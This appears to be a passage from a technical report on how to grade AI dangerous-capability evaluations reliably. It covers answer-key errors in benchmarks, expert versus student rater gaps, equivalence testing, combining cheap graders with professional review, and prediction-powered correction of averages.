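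Phan and colleagues replied with their own review of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, so much of the difference between the audit and the reply may come from how each counted disagreement. For the public exam as a whole, Phan and colleagues estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4%.

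The organisers' selection method probably made the problem worse. They accepted a question only if leading models failed it, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the key is wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and models can correctly answer 80% of them. The models fail 190 of the 950 sound questions and are marked wrong on all 50 questions with wrong keys. Wrong keys therefore rise from 5% of submitted questions to 21% of accepted ones. Any evaluator who keeps only the questions that models get wrong runs the same risk.

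Phan and colleagues recruited students from leading American universities to help check Humanity's Last Exam by solving a sample of questions in full. The organisers, question writers and students discussed any errors the students flagged until everyone agreed. A student who works through a whole solution can catch an error that a professional misses in a five-minute review. After its own audit, FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

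Physics tests had similar problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty members and graduate researchers audit six of them. In the three tests with questions from public sources, the auditors examined 152 cases that the original grading had marked wrong and attributed only four to errors by the model. In one case, an automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key expressed the same quantity as √6P/18.

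On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% after the audit. The score rose because the number of questions fell from 202 to 116, while the average number the model got right fell only slightly, from about 96 to 91. The original score was clearly too low, but the new one may be somewhat too high because the experts looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to fail on every attempt. They would not have found wrong answers that the original grader had accepted.

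By October 2026, a model's answers were exposing errors by leading specialists. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations contributed by experts in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The team had at first marked several of those 49 wrong, but then consulted the experts and found subtle errors in the original solutions. Each corrected solution matched Astra's.

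A student grading from the original key would have marked those answers wrong, and so would most professionals unless they redid the calculation, which could take a day. Errors in the key matter more as models improve. Suppose 10% of the answers in a key are wrong. If a model is right half the time, about 9% of the answers marked wrong are actually correct. If it is right 98% of the time, the figure is 83%. In a dangerous-capability test, a grader who followed the key faithfully would therefore understate what the model can do.

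### When experience makes people accurate

The physicists could settle their disputes by checking the mathematics, but people in many professions have to rely on judgement. The psychologist James Shanteau argued in *Competence in Experts* (1992) that whether such judgement deserves trust depends on the task as well as the person. Livestock judges and chess masters tend to perform well, while parole officers and stockbrokers tend to perform badly. Experts do better when they judge stable, physical things, can break the problem into parts, see similar cases repeatedly and find out whether they were right. Making a buffer meets these conditions much better than predicting whether a group of people could carry out an attack, which does not fit them well.

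Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar conclusion in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), although Kahneman was known for studying experts' errors and Klein for studying their successes. They agreed that people develop skilled intuition only if the environment is regular enough to learn from and they get plenty of practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, which is a reason to be careful about selecting the most confident experts, as Kim and colleagues did for their smaller panel, or the most confident judgements, as in TASTE.

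Researchers who use the "lens model" try to measure where accuracy comes from. They give people a set of cues, such as the features of a biopsy slide, and compare their judgements with what actually happened. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, give the equation. Leaving out a term that is usually small, it is

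accuracy = G × R<sub>e</sub> × R<sub>s</sub>

Accuracy is the correlation between a person's judgements and the outcomes. G is how well the person's use of the cues matches the cues' real importance, R<sub>e</sub> is how well the cues predict the outcome, and R<sub>s</sub> is how consistently the person uses them.

A grader's cues are the contents of the written plan. Suppose a professional has a G of 0.9, a student has a G of 0.6, and both have an R<sub>s</sub> of 0.8. If the plan predicts the outcome very well, with an R<sub>e</sub> of 0.95, the professional's accuracy is 0.68 and the student's is 0.46. If R<sub>e</sub> is 0.3, because success depends mostly on things the plan doesn't mention, accuracy falls to 0.22 for the professional and 0.14 for the student, which is too low for either to be much use.

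Agreement between graders would not reveal this. If two professionals weigh the cues in the same way and each has an R<sub>s</sub> of 0.8, their grades will correlate at about 0.64 whatever R<sub>e</sub> is. A rubric can raise agreement by making graders more consistent, without making the plan any more informative about what would happen in the lab.

Kaufmann and colleagues analysed 31 studies containing 49 judgement tasks. In one task, nine doctors estimated how likely patients were to have serious coronary artery disease, and their estimates correlated at 0.47 with the results of an X-ray examination of the arteries. An earlier meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were less accurate than novices overall, but it did not control for the field, so the experts may have had harder tasks. Its finding therefore does not show that students grade biology better than biologists.

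### Grading plans that nobody carries out

Kaufmann and colleagues left out studies in which people received feedback during the task, because professionals often get none in everyday work. A doctor may never see a patient again, and a manager may not learn whether a decision was right. Graders in dangerous-capability evaluations are in an even worse position because nobody carries out the plans they grade, so a grader who has been too lenient for years has no way of finding out.

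Professionals get feedback on parts of the work. A chemist who has set a buffer's pH at the wrong temperature has probably seen the reading drift, and a virologist knows which cultures tend to fail. But neither regularly watches a novice follow long written instructions, and almost nobody gets useful feedback on whether such a plan would lead to mass casualties. Professionals' advantage over students is therefore probably most reliable on individual technical steps. Amazon's technical and operational experts disagreed widely about the biological plans, and neither group could have learned which was closer to correct by doing more grading.

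In safer fields, researchers can check expert judgement against results. Baig and colleagues cite two examples from AI research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues asked experts which of two research ideas had done better in experiments. The experts were right about 49% of the time, no better than guessing. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues had 43 researchers carry out ideas written either by experts or by a language model. After seeing the results, reviewers lowered their scores significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts' ideas. An uplift study that grades only written plans could overstate the model's effect in the same way.

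These were computer experiments, and predicting whether a new research idea will work is probably harder than predicting whether an established laboratory procedure will. There seems to be no published study in which people carried out AI-written biology or chemistry protocols and compared the results with grades from both professionals and students.

Such a test would be cheap to run with harmless protocols. Technicians could follow 50 buffer protocols exactly as written and measure the pH and concentration of each result. The evaluator could then check whether the chemists' or the students' grades better predicted those results. Some novices should follow the same protocols too, because an experienced technician may supply a missing temperature without noticing. The graders would also need to know whether they were predicting a technician's success or a novice's.

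## Whether the rater gap is stable across tasks

If students grade buffer protocols one point too high because they are generous graders in general, an evaluator can correct their grades on other procedures by subtracting that point. But if the grades are too high because the students don't know how much temperature affects Tris, the correction will fail on tasks where temperature matters less, or where something else they don't know matters more.

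### Five parts of a grade

A simple model treats a grade as a sum:

grade = answer quality + group offset + group-by-task difference + individual severity + noise

Suppose a student gives an 8 to a buffer protocol that deserves a 5. The three extra points might break down like this.

| Part | Points | In this example | What reduces the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | 5 | The reference grade | Does not apply |
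| Group offset | +1 | Students are generous on every task | Subtracting it |
| Group-by-task difference | +2 | Students overlook the temperature, which matters here | Giving this task to professionals |
| Individual severity | −1 | This student is stricter than most | Averaging over more students |
| Noise | +1 | The student skimmed a line | Averaging over more grades |

Generalizability theory is a set of statistical methods for estimating how much each factor contributes to the variation in grades. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying the theory to language models that rate texts, describes the theory's central question as how far a score from one set of conditions holds under others that the researcher would find equally acceptable.

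Facets are the conditions that vary, such as the task and the grader. A facet is random if the researcher could swap its conditions for others like them, and fixed if those conditions are the only ones of interest. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* treats the kind of rater as fixed, because it compares only older adults and their proxies. In a grading study, the grader's group (student or professional) is also fixed. Tasks and individual students are random, because the next evaluation will probably have different ones.

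An evaluator can estimate the parts separately only if several people from each group grade the same answers to several tasks. If only one student grades each task, the evaluator can't tell whether that student is strict or all students are strict on that task.

Some sources of error matter only for some uses of the scores. The tutorial uses "relative error" for errors that can reorder answers, such as group-by-task differences. Absolute error also includes shifts in the whole scale, such as a group offset, so it's the relevant measure when an evaluator compares a score with a threshold.

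*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows how to estimate such parts with regression. The method was designed to compare autograders with human experts, but an evaluator could use it to compare students with experts instead. The regression can include the type of grader, each individual's severity, the interaction between grader and item, and the length of the answer. It gives a range of plausible values for each effect, which is useful when there are only a few graders. The paper's examples use simulated data, so they don't measure any real gap.

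### Two panels with the same average gap

The two invented student panels below both grade one point too high on average.

| Panel | Gap on task 1 | Gap on task 2 | Average gap | Gaps after subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous on everything | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 and 0 |
| Depends on the task | +3 | −1 | +1 | +2 and −2 |

Subtracting a point makes the generous panel's grades correct, but the other panel's grades are off by 2 points on average both before and after the correction. On a third task, the correction should still work for the generous panel, but the evaluator can't predict whether the other panel will grade too high or too low. In practice, though, two tasks are far too few to show that a gap is constant, since two gaps of +1 could easily be a coincidence.

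Medical schools have looked for such gaps in clinical examinations, where trainees move between short exercises called stations. In *Agreement between simulated patients and faculty*, three people scored the communication skills of each of 32 trainees at each of six stations: a specialist in the subject, a faculty member from another field, and a simulated patient (someone trained to play the patient).

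| Examiner | Average score | Standard deviation over stations | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 49.2 | 3.9 | 45.1 to 56.1 |
| Other faculty | 53.7 | 4.9 | 45.1 to 57.7 |
| Simulated patients | 65.2 | 11.7 | 51.1 to 78.9 |

The simulated patients scored trainees 16 points higher than the specialists did on average, but the gap must have varied between stations. A constant gap would have given both groups' scores the same standard deviation, but it was 11.7 for the simulated patients and 3.9 for the specialists. The gap's own standard deviation between stations must therefore be at least 7.8 points (11.7 − 3.9). Each group had six members for six stations, so each person probably stayed at one station. If so, some of the variation may come from how severe individual raters were rather than from differences between tasks.

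A gap can also affect only part of a scoring sheet. *Examiner effect on the objective structured clinical exam* compared local examiners at five medical schools with a reference examiner who scored the same students. The local examiners gave higher scores for knowledge and technique, but their communication scores showed no trend. Lowering their total scores to compensate would correct the knowledge and technique scores but distort the communication scores.

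### A measured gap in chemistry and biology

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, report a rare measurement from a dangerous-capability evaluation. They tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks and used GPT-4o-mini, by then an old model, to score most of the results. Three experts in chemical and biological safety independently scored a sample of 50 conversations and 50 answers without seeing the name of the tested model or GPT-4o-mini's scores.

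GPT-4o-mini is not a student, and its errors don't tell us what a student's would be. But the same analysis would work for students.

Raters scored the conversations for defence, meaning how well a model resisted increasingly forceful requests for dangerous help, where 100 was the safest score. They scored the answers for harm, meaning how usable the dangerous content was, where 100 was the most harmful.

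| Grader | Average defence score | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 62.9 | 46.1 |
| Expert 2 | 62.1 | 43.7 |
| Expert 3 | 51.2 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5 | 60.4 |

The experts' intraclass correlations for absolute agreement were 0.912 for defence and 0.853 for harm, even though Expert 3 was about 11 points stricter than the others on defence and about 9 points stricter on harm. The correlations were high because these differences were small compared with the variation in quality among the conversations and answers. An evaluator who hired only one of the three experts would still get noticeably different scores depending on which one they chose.

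Expert 3 also scored in steps of five and never used the top of the harm scale. When Jin and colleagues stretched Expert 3's harm scores to cover the full range, the intraclass correlation rose to 0.907 and GPT-4o-mini's average gap fell from 18.4 points to 15.4. About a sixth of the apparent gap therefore came from how Expert 3 used the scale.

GPT-4o-mini's average gap was 23.8 points for defence and 18.4 for harm, but the gap varied a lot with the severity of what the model was scoring. The table gives the median gap for each majority verdict from the experts.

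| Experts' verdict | Gap in defence score | Gap in harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | +3.5 | +31.7 |
| Borderline | +33.2 | +25.5 |
| Unsafe | +46.0 | +2.3 |

GPT-4o-mini added the most points where the experts gave low scores and the fewest where they gave high ones. This pattern fits both columns, even though Jin and colleagues describe the two gaps as moving in opposite directions, because the scales also run in opposite directions. The translation crowd was similarly most lenient towards the worst translations.

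Grouping by the experts' verdicts can exaggerate this pattern, because an item that the experts happened to score too low will show a larger gap. For defence, the pattern also appears when items are grouped by GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, with average gaps of 17, 31 and 40 points. Random errors in GPT-4o-mini's scores would have pushed those figures the other way, so the defence pattern is probably real. The same check isn't possible for harm because GPT-4o-mini gave no verdicts on it.

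Subtracting the average gap of 18.4 points from GPT-4o-mini's harm scores would hide the unsafe answers, which matter most. Its scores for those answers were typically only 2.3 points too high, so the correction would make them about 16 points too low.

Jin and colleagues conclude that their scores are suitable for ranking models but not for measuring absolute risk. Even the harm ranking is fragile, because the average harm scores of all 12 models lay within 8.6 points of each other and the choice of autograder affected some models more than others. GPT-4o-mini scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher than five other autograders did on average, but it scored answers from other companies' models only 1.4 to 2.6 points higher.

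### Why more tasks help more than more answers

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the average gap between students and professionals. The true gap varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and noise adds a standard deviation of 2 points to the gap on each answer. With T tasks and n answers per task, the standard error of the estimate is

√(1.5² / T + 2² / (T × n))

The first term shrinks only when the evaluator adds tasks.

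| Tasks | Answers per task | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.25 |

Doubling the number of answers to the same five tasks barely reduces the error, while spreading 100 answers over 50 tasks cuts it by more than half. Using 100 tasks with one answer each is slightly more precise, but a second answer to each task makes it easier to separate the group-by-task difference from noise.

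A new task costs more than a new answer because someone has to write a rubric for it. If writing a task costs as much as grading ten answers, the most efficient number of answers per task is √(10 × 2² / 1.5²), or about four. For the price of 5 tasks with 20 answers each, the evaluator could use 10 tasks with 5 answers each and reduce the standard error from 0.70 to 0.55.

The same arithmetic applies when researchers measure people's abilities. *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests* analysed a selection test for managers. Real differences between candidates made up 53% of the variation in scores. Another 30% came from candidates doing well on some parts of the test and badly on others, and only 3% came from differences in how severely raters scored. These shares imply a reliability of 0.58 for one rater scoring one part. Adding a second rater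 would raise it to 0.61, and adding a second part instead would raise it to 0.73.

The standard error also depends on the number of students. If individual severity has a standard deviation of 1 point, three students add 1²/3 to the expression under the square root, so the standard error can't fall below 0.58 however many tasks they grade. RAND's pilot had only three assistants. With ten students, the limit is 0.32. An evaluator who will keep using the same three students can ignore this term, because the correction is then meant to remove the leniency those three share.

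According to *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25 in a UK clinical examination for doctors. How much raters differ depends on the task. In *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, which used crowd workers to rate creative answers, differences between raters accounted for 27% of the variation on one kind of task and 57% on another. A panel large enough for one kind of task may therefore be too small for another.

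Evaluators who treat each grade as independent can easily underestimate how many graders they need. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters for one dataset of toxicity ratings rose from 9 to 20 when the analysis accounted for how raters behave across items.

Grading more tasks gives a better estimate of the average gap, but the gap still varies just as much from task to task. An evaluator who knew the average exactly and subtracted it would still be off by about 1.5 points on a typical new task. Over 20 new tasks, these errors would partly cancel, leaving a standard error of 0.34 in the model's average score. A correction can therefore be good enough for an average over many tasks but useless for a single plan. It also assumes that the new tasks are similar to the old ones, so estimating it on 100 buffer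 tasks would not make it safe to use on pathogen tasks.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose students and professionals grade answers to 10 tasks, and the students' grades are 0.3 points higher on average. The gap varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 2 points, about what the previous example implies with two answers per task. An ordinary significance test finds no significant difference, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.1 to 1.7, so the students could still be as much as 1.7 points too generous on average.

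Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the study was too small or noisy to find one. This ambiguity affects some comparisons of examiners. In *Formative assessment of practical skills with peer-assessors*, student examiners agreed well with their supervisors, and the researchers concluded that suitably prepared students could replace experts. The good agreement supports this conclusion, but the failure to demonstrate systematic differences adds little without a limit on how large a difference the researchers might have missed.

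An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the gap is small. The evaluator chooses a margin, such as 1 point in either direction, then tests the hypotheses that the average gap is at least +1 and that it is at most −1. Rejecting both at the 5% level shows that the average gap is within the margin. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that this is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin.

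| Tasks | Average gap | 95% interval | Significant difference? | 90% interval | Equivalent within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | −1.1 to 1.7 | No | −0.9 to 1.5 | Not shown |
| 100 | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.7 | No | 0.0 to 0.6 | Yes |

By Lakens's formula, about 35 tasks would give an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 1 point if the true average gap were zero. A margin of half a point would require nearly 140 tasks.

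The evaluator has to fix the margin before seeing the grades, since almost any panel can pass if the margin is wide enough. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) did this to show that its edits had not changed how good people thought some texts were. An ordinary test found no significant difference in any of eight comparisons, so the paper then showed that each difference was within its margin of 0.3 points on a 5-point scale.

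Tomek and colleagues say that the margin should depend on the consequences of acting on the result. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect. That would be a bad rule for safety evaluations because the smallest studies would get the widest margins. The margin can also differ by direction. An evaluator who worries more about missed warnings than false alarms could allow students to be a point too generous but only a third of a point too strict.

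The gap between two groups of raters can vary across tasks even when their grades are equivalent on average. If students graded 50 tasks 2 points too high and 50 tasks 2 points too low, the average gap would be zero, and the students would pass the test above. The evaluator needs a second requirement, such as a limit on the share of tasks where the gap exceeds 1 point, or a separate equivalence test for each kind of task.

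### Testing a substitute against each professional

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a different test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They designed it to decide whether a language model can replace a human rater, but the procedure doesn't require the substitute to be a machine.

With a panel of three chemists, the evaluator first sets aside Chemist A's grades. For each answer, the evaluator checks whether the student's grade or Chemist A's is closer to the other two chemists' grades. Suppose that, over 100 answers, the student is closer on 30, Chemist A is closer on 40, and they tie on 30. Ties count for both, so the student is at least as close on 60% of the answers and Chemist A on 70%.

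The evaluator then tests whether Chemist A's lead of 10 percentage points is significantly smaller than epsilon, an allowance that reflects how much cheaper the substitute is. They repeat this for the other two chemists and correct for running several tests. The student passes by winning against at least half the panel, which here means at least two of the three chemists.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an epsilon of 0.2 when the humans on the panel are experts. If they did equally well against all three chemists, the student would fail with 100 answers but pass with 300 in the same proportions. The student would then pass despite losing to each chemist more often than winning. That may be reasonable for a language model that costs almost nothing, but a vetted student saves much less money and should get a smaller epsilon. Calderon and colleagues accept any value the researcher can justify,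 and they list the consequences of mistakes among the reasons to consider.

The test also doesn't account for the size of each error. A student who was slightly closer than the chemist on most answers could still pass despite being six points off on the rest. Another weakness appears when nearly all answers deserve the same grade. Most summaries in SummEval got a 5 for consistency, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who always answered 5 would pass. Grades in uplift studies can be just as lopsided. In Reflection's trial, a student who gave every plan a zero would have been right about 17 of the 20 but missed the highest-scoring one. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rarer grades.

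They recommend testing each domain separately, because a substitute can pass in one and fail in another. For images of skin lesions, the language models passed on features related to colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. The test needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items, or more with stricter allowances. If only one professional is available, a modified version compares how closely a language model and a non-expert match that person's grades. This could help an evaluator choose between an autograder and students, but it can't show that either is as good as a second professional.

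The original test doesn't suit crowds well because it requires each person on the panel to grade many items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated ten pairs each, which left too little data for the individual comparisons to be informative. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the substitute's, and measures how Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, the substitute may increase disagreement by at most 10%, so an alpha of 0.80 among the humans can fall to 0.78 in the mixed panel, and an alpha of 0.40 can fall to 0.34.

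Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 datasets. With the default prompting, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. Every model passed on a dataset of restaurant reviews, and none passed on one about persuasion. About 100 items were often enough.

They advise against using the test when the humans' alpha is below 0.2. In their simulations, a substitute that answered at random could start to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. This is a realistic danger in laboratory work. Kim and colleagues' eight experts disagreed about which recipes were feasible, so a student who matched them as well as they matched each other would not have shown any ability to judge feasibility.

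*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard, which requires that agreement neither fall nor rise by more than a set margin. A language model met it for film ratings (p = 0.004) but not for fact-checking political claims (p = 0.155). In an equivalence test, a small p-value is evidence of similarity. Omar and colleagues object that this standard rejects a substitute who captures the experts' shared judgement better than a typical expert does. Their test makes more sense for choosing a grader. But both tests treat the panel's shared view as correct, so a student who made the same mistakes as the professionals would do well on either.

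### When to test again

A new rubric needs a new test if it changes what graders have to know or how their mistakes affect the total score. Specifying the acid and the temperature in the buffer rubric might remove most of the students' gap. Making the rubric gated could turn a 3-point gap into a 10-point one even if the students' knowledge stays the same. Adding a synonym to an existing line probably needs only a spot check.

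Evaluators should, by default, retest their graders with each new generation of models, because the rater gap can depend on how good the answers are. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) examined about 800 high-school students' answers to two biology questions. AI graders agreed with an expert less often on middling answers than on very good or very bad ones, whereas a second human expert showed no such drop. If student graders had the same weakness, they could pass a test on an older model's mostly hopeless protocols and then do badly on a newer model's half-right ones.

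The evaluator could skip the full test if the new model's answers were similar to the old ones in quality, length and format. Professionals would have to grade a sample to check quality, since relying on the students' grades would assume those grades were still accurate. With the spread used above, the evaluator would need about 35 tasks with two answers each to show that the average gap had stayed within 1 point of its old value. This estimate assumes that the old value is known precisely and that the gap has not changed.

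New graders and new training can also change the gap. In *The role of training in student examiner rating performance*, training brought the scores third-year medical students gave closer to those fifth-year students gave at physical examination stations, but not at history-taking stations. The evaluator should therefore remeasure the gap on each kind of task after training.

The same grader can become stricter or more lenient over weeks of grading. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, describes how examiners check for this in high-stakes exams by hiding scripts with known scores among the ordinary ones. An evaluator could do the same with protocols that professionals have already graded, as long as the students don't recognise them.

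## Combining cheap graders, autograders and a few professionals

Students who fail a test of equivalence with professionals can still do much of the grading if professionals do the rest. An evaluator can average several students' grades, train the students, give more weight to the better ones, or have professionals regrade some of the answers. Which of these helps depends on the kind of error. Mistakes that most of the cheap graders share are the hardest to remove.

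### What averaging removes

Suppose each student's grades contain random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that any two students' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of k students then has an error with a standard deviation of

2 × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

| Students | Error if ρ = 0.1 | Error if ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.55 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 1.37 |
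| 100 | 0.66 | 1.27 |
| No limit | 0.63 | 1.26 |

A hundred students whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 are no better than three whose errors have a correlation of 0.1.

Students' errors are correlated when they have the same gaps in their knowledge. If none of them knows that the pH of Tris depends on temperature, they all overgrade the same protocols. Mistakes from individual habits, such as one student skimming and another disliking abbreviations, fall on different answers and partly cancel when the grades are averaged. Leniency that is the same on every answer doesn't affect the correlation, but averaging doesn't reduce that leniency either. If nine students each add three points, their average is three points too high.

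Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured these correlations for nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and the majority of 100 human labels served as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Using models from different companies hardly helped, since their errors were almost as correlated as those of models from the same company (0.39 against 0.44).

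Human panels did better. Kohli estimates that ten annotators were worth four to six independent ones, depending on the dataset. This is mildly encouraging for student panels, but the correct answer was defined as the human majority's answer, so any mistake that most people made counted as correct. An evaluator who compared students with their own consensus would also miss the mistakes that most of them made.

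Newer models have similar problems. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compared OpenAI models as judges of where an AI agent's run had gone wrong. Four of the judges fell into two lineages with different biases, and the two GPT-6 models agreed with each other far more often than with GPT-5.5 or o3. Agreement between two GPT-6 autograders is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

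### Training and weighting the graders

Training graders on scored examples can correct a mistake they all make, which averaging their scores cannot. If students see several buffer protocols that lost points for omitting the temperature, with a chemist's explanation, they will probably start checking for it.

Something similar can work for autograders. In *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, GPT-4o scored school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence. Its agreement with human scorers (kappa) was 0.73 to 0.75 when it had a rubric, example answers for calibration and human oversight. Agreement fell to −0.05 when the researchers stripped the context from the prompts and removed the oversight. They changed both at once, so the result doesn't show how much the examples contributed.

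Training may not carry over to the next task. Pencharz and colleagues report that their autograder's scores correlated strongly with experts' grades only after several rounds of changes to the rubric and the prompt. Little of that work was reusable for a task in another scientific field. Training can also make graders more alike, because students who learn from one chemist may pick up that chemist's blind spots. It's safer to use examples from several professionals and then test the students on new answers.

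Another approach is to give more accurate graders more weight. Suppose three students independently grade answers pass or fail, and one is right 90% of the time while the other two are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 79% of the time, which is worse than following the best student alone. The best weight for a student with accuracy p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). That gives the best student 2.20 and the others 0.41 each, so the best student always outvotes them.

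The difficulty is knowing who is accurate. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates this without any reference grades:

1. Take the majority verdict on each answer as a first guess.
2. Estimate how often each grader passes the answers that the guess passes, and how often they pass the ones it fails.
3. Use those rates to weight the graders and make a better guess.
4. Repeat until the guesses stop changing.

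This works well if the graders make different mistakes. But if two of the three students don't know about the temperature, the method counts their agreement as evidence that the third, who does know, is unreliable. When Kohli applied it to the nine models, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.7% on one dataset and rose from 88.7% to 89.5% on another. Weighting the models by their accuracy against the correct answers gained at most 0.2 percentage points on any dataset.

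On three of Kohli's four datasets, the best single model beat every weighted combination in the main comparison. An evaluator with some professional grades may therefore gain more by using those grades to find the best student than by weighting every student. With a small sample of grades, though, the evaluator could easily pick the wrong student, especially if several are about equally good.

### Sending the doubtful answers to professionals

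An evaluation uses professionals' time more efficiently if they review only the answers that need their expertise, most obviously those on which students disagree and those with grades close to the pass mark.

Kohli's figures allow a rough test of the first rule. The nine models disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items, and about 251 of the panel's 280 errors were on those items. If experts had graded every disputed item without error, the error rate would have fallen from 28% to about 3%, but they would have had to grade two-thirds of the items.

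The other 29 errors would have gone undetected, because all nine models gave the same wrong answer. The unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong only about 0.02% of the time. Errors like these may also lean in one direction. About half of the confusions on items that every model got wrong were cases where the models marked a contradiction and the human majority did not.

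The unworkable buffer protocol with 6.06 grams of Tris hydrochloride could produce the same kind of error. If all three students give it a 10, they agree and the grade is as far above the pass mark as possible, so the protocol wouldn't go to the professionals, who would instead receive protocols that somebody doubted.

How well the second rule works depends on the width of the band the evaluator chooses around the pass mark. If a student's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, a plan the student grades 8 has about a 7% chance of deserving less than 5 (assuming normally distributed errors and no other information about the plan). An evaluator who sent professionals only the plans graded from 4 to 6 would miss such an error.

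An autograder that agrees well with experts on a multi-point scale may still be unreliable on pass-or-fail verdicts. In *RECITE* (2026), ten domain experts checked GPT-4o's ratings of revised eligibility criteria. On a scale from 0 to 4, GPT-4o's kappa with the experts was 0.69, within the range of the experts' agreement with each other. On whether the criteria were acceptable, kappa was 0.29. The comparison exaggerates the drop because the kappa used for the full scale gives credit for near misses. The 0.29 figure is also very imprecise. Still, evaluators whose decisions depend on passes and fails should measure agreement on those verdicts.

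Professionals may not be good at guessing which autograded answers need checking, either. Hardy (2026) pooled 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's short answers. The difficulty of a scoring task for human experts had no detectable effect on the models' performance, and the models did worst on some of the tasks that people found easiest.

Under the AI Security Institute's procedure for long-form tasks, experts check some of the autograder's confident grades. For each task, Pencharz and colleagues randomly chose five plans that the autograder considered feasible and gave them to two experts. The experts downgraded most of the plans they checked, which revealed false alarms. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that the autograder also wrongly gives low scores to valid approaches that the rubric doesn't list, but the experts couldn't catch this mistake because they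 received no low-scoring plans. An evaluator also needs to give professionals a random sample of the plans that the autograder confidently fails.

### Correcting the average with a random sample

Professional grades on a random sample of answers can also correct the students' average. Suppose students grade 400 answers and give them an average score of 6.2. Professionals then regrade 40 of them, chosen at random.

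| | All 400 answers | The random 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Students' average | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Professionals' average | Unknown | 5.2 |

On the 40 answers, the students' grades were 1.2 points too high on average, so the corrected average for all 400 is 6.2 − 1.2 = 5.0. The professionals' average of 5.2 would also have been a fair estimate, but it doesn't adjust for the 40 answers being slightly better than the rest, as the students' grades suggest they were.

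This is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023. For pass-or-fail grades, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the corrected average is unbiased for any sample size. This holds even if the cheap grader is bad, but a bad grader makes the estimate less precise. If the answers' true quality has a standard deviation of q and the rater gap varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of g, the standard error in this example is

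√(q² / 400 + g² × (1/40 − 1/400))

With q at 2.5 points, the results are as follows.

| Variation in the rater gap (g) | Standard error | Professional grades that would be as precise on their own |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 400 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 164 |
| 2.5 | 0.40 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 29 |

If students are wrong by the same amount on every answer, 40 professional grades are as good as 400. If the gap varies as much as the answers' quality does, the student grades add nothing, and if it varies more, the evaluator would do better to ignore them. In practice, the evaluator would have to estimate g from the same 40 answers.

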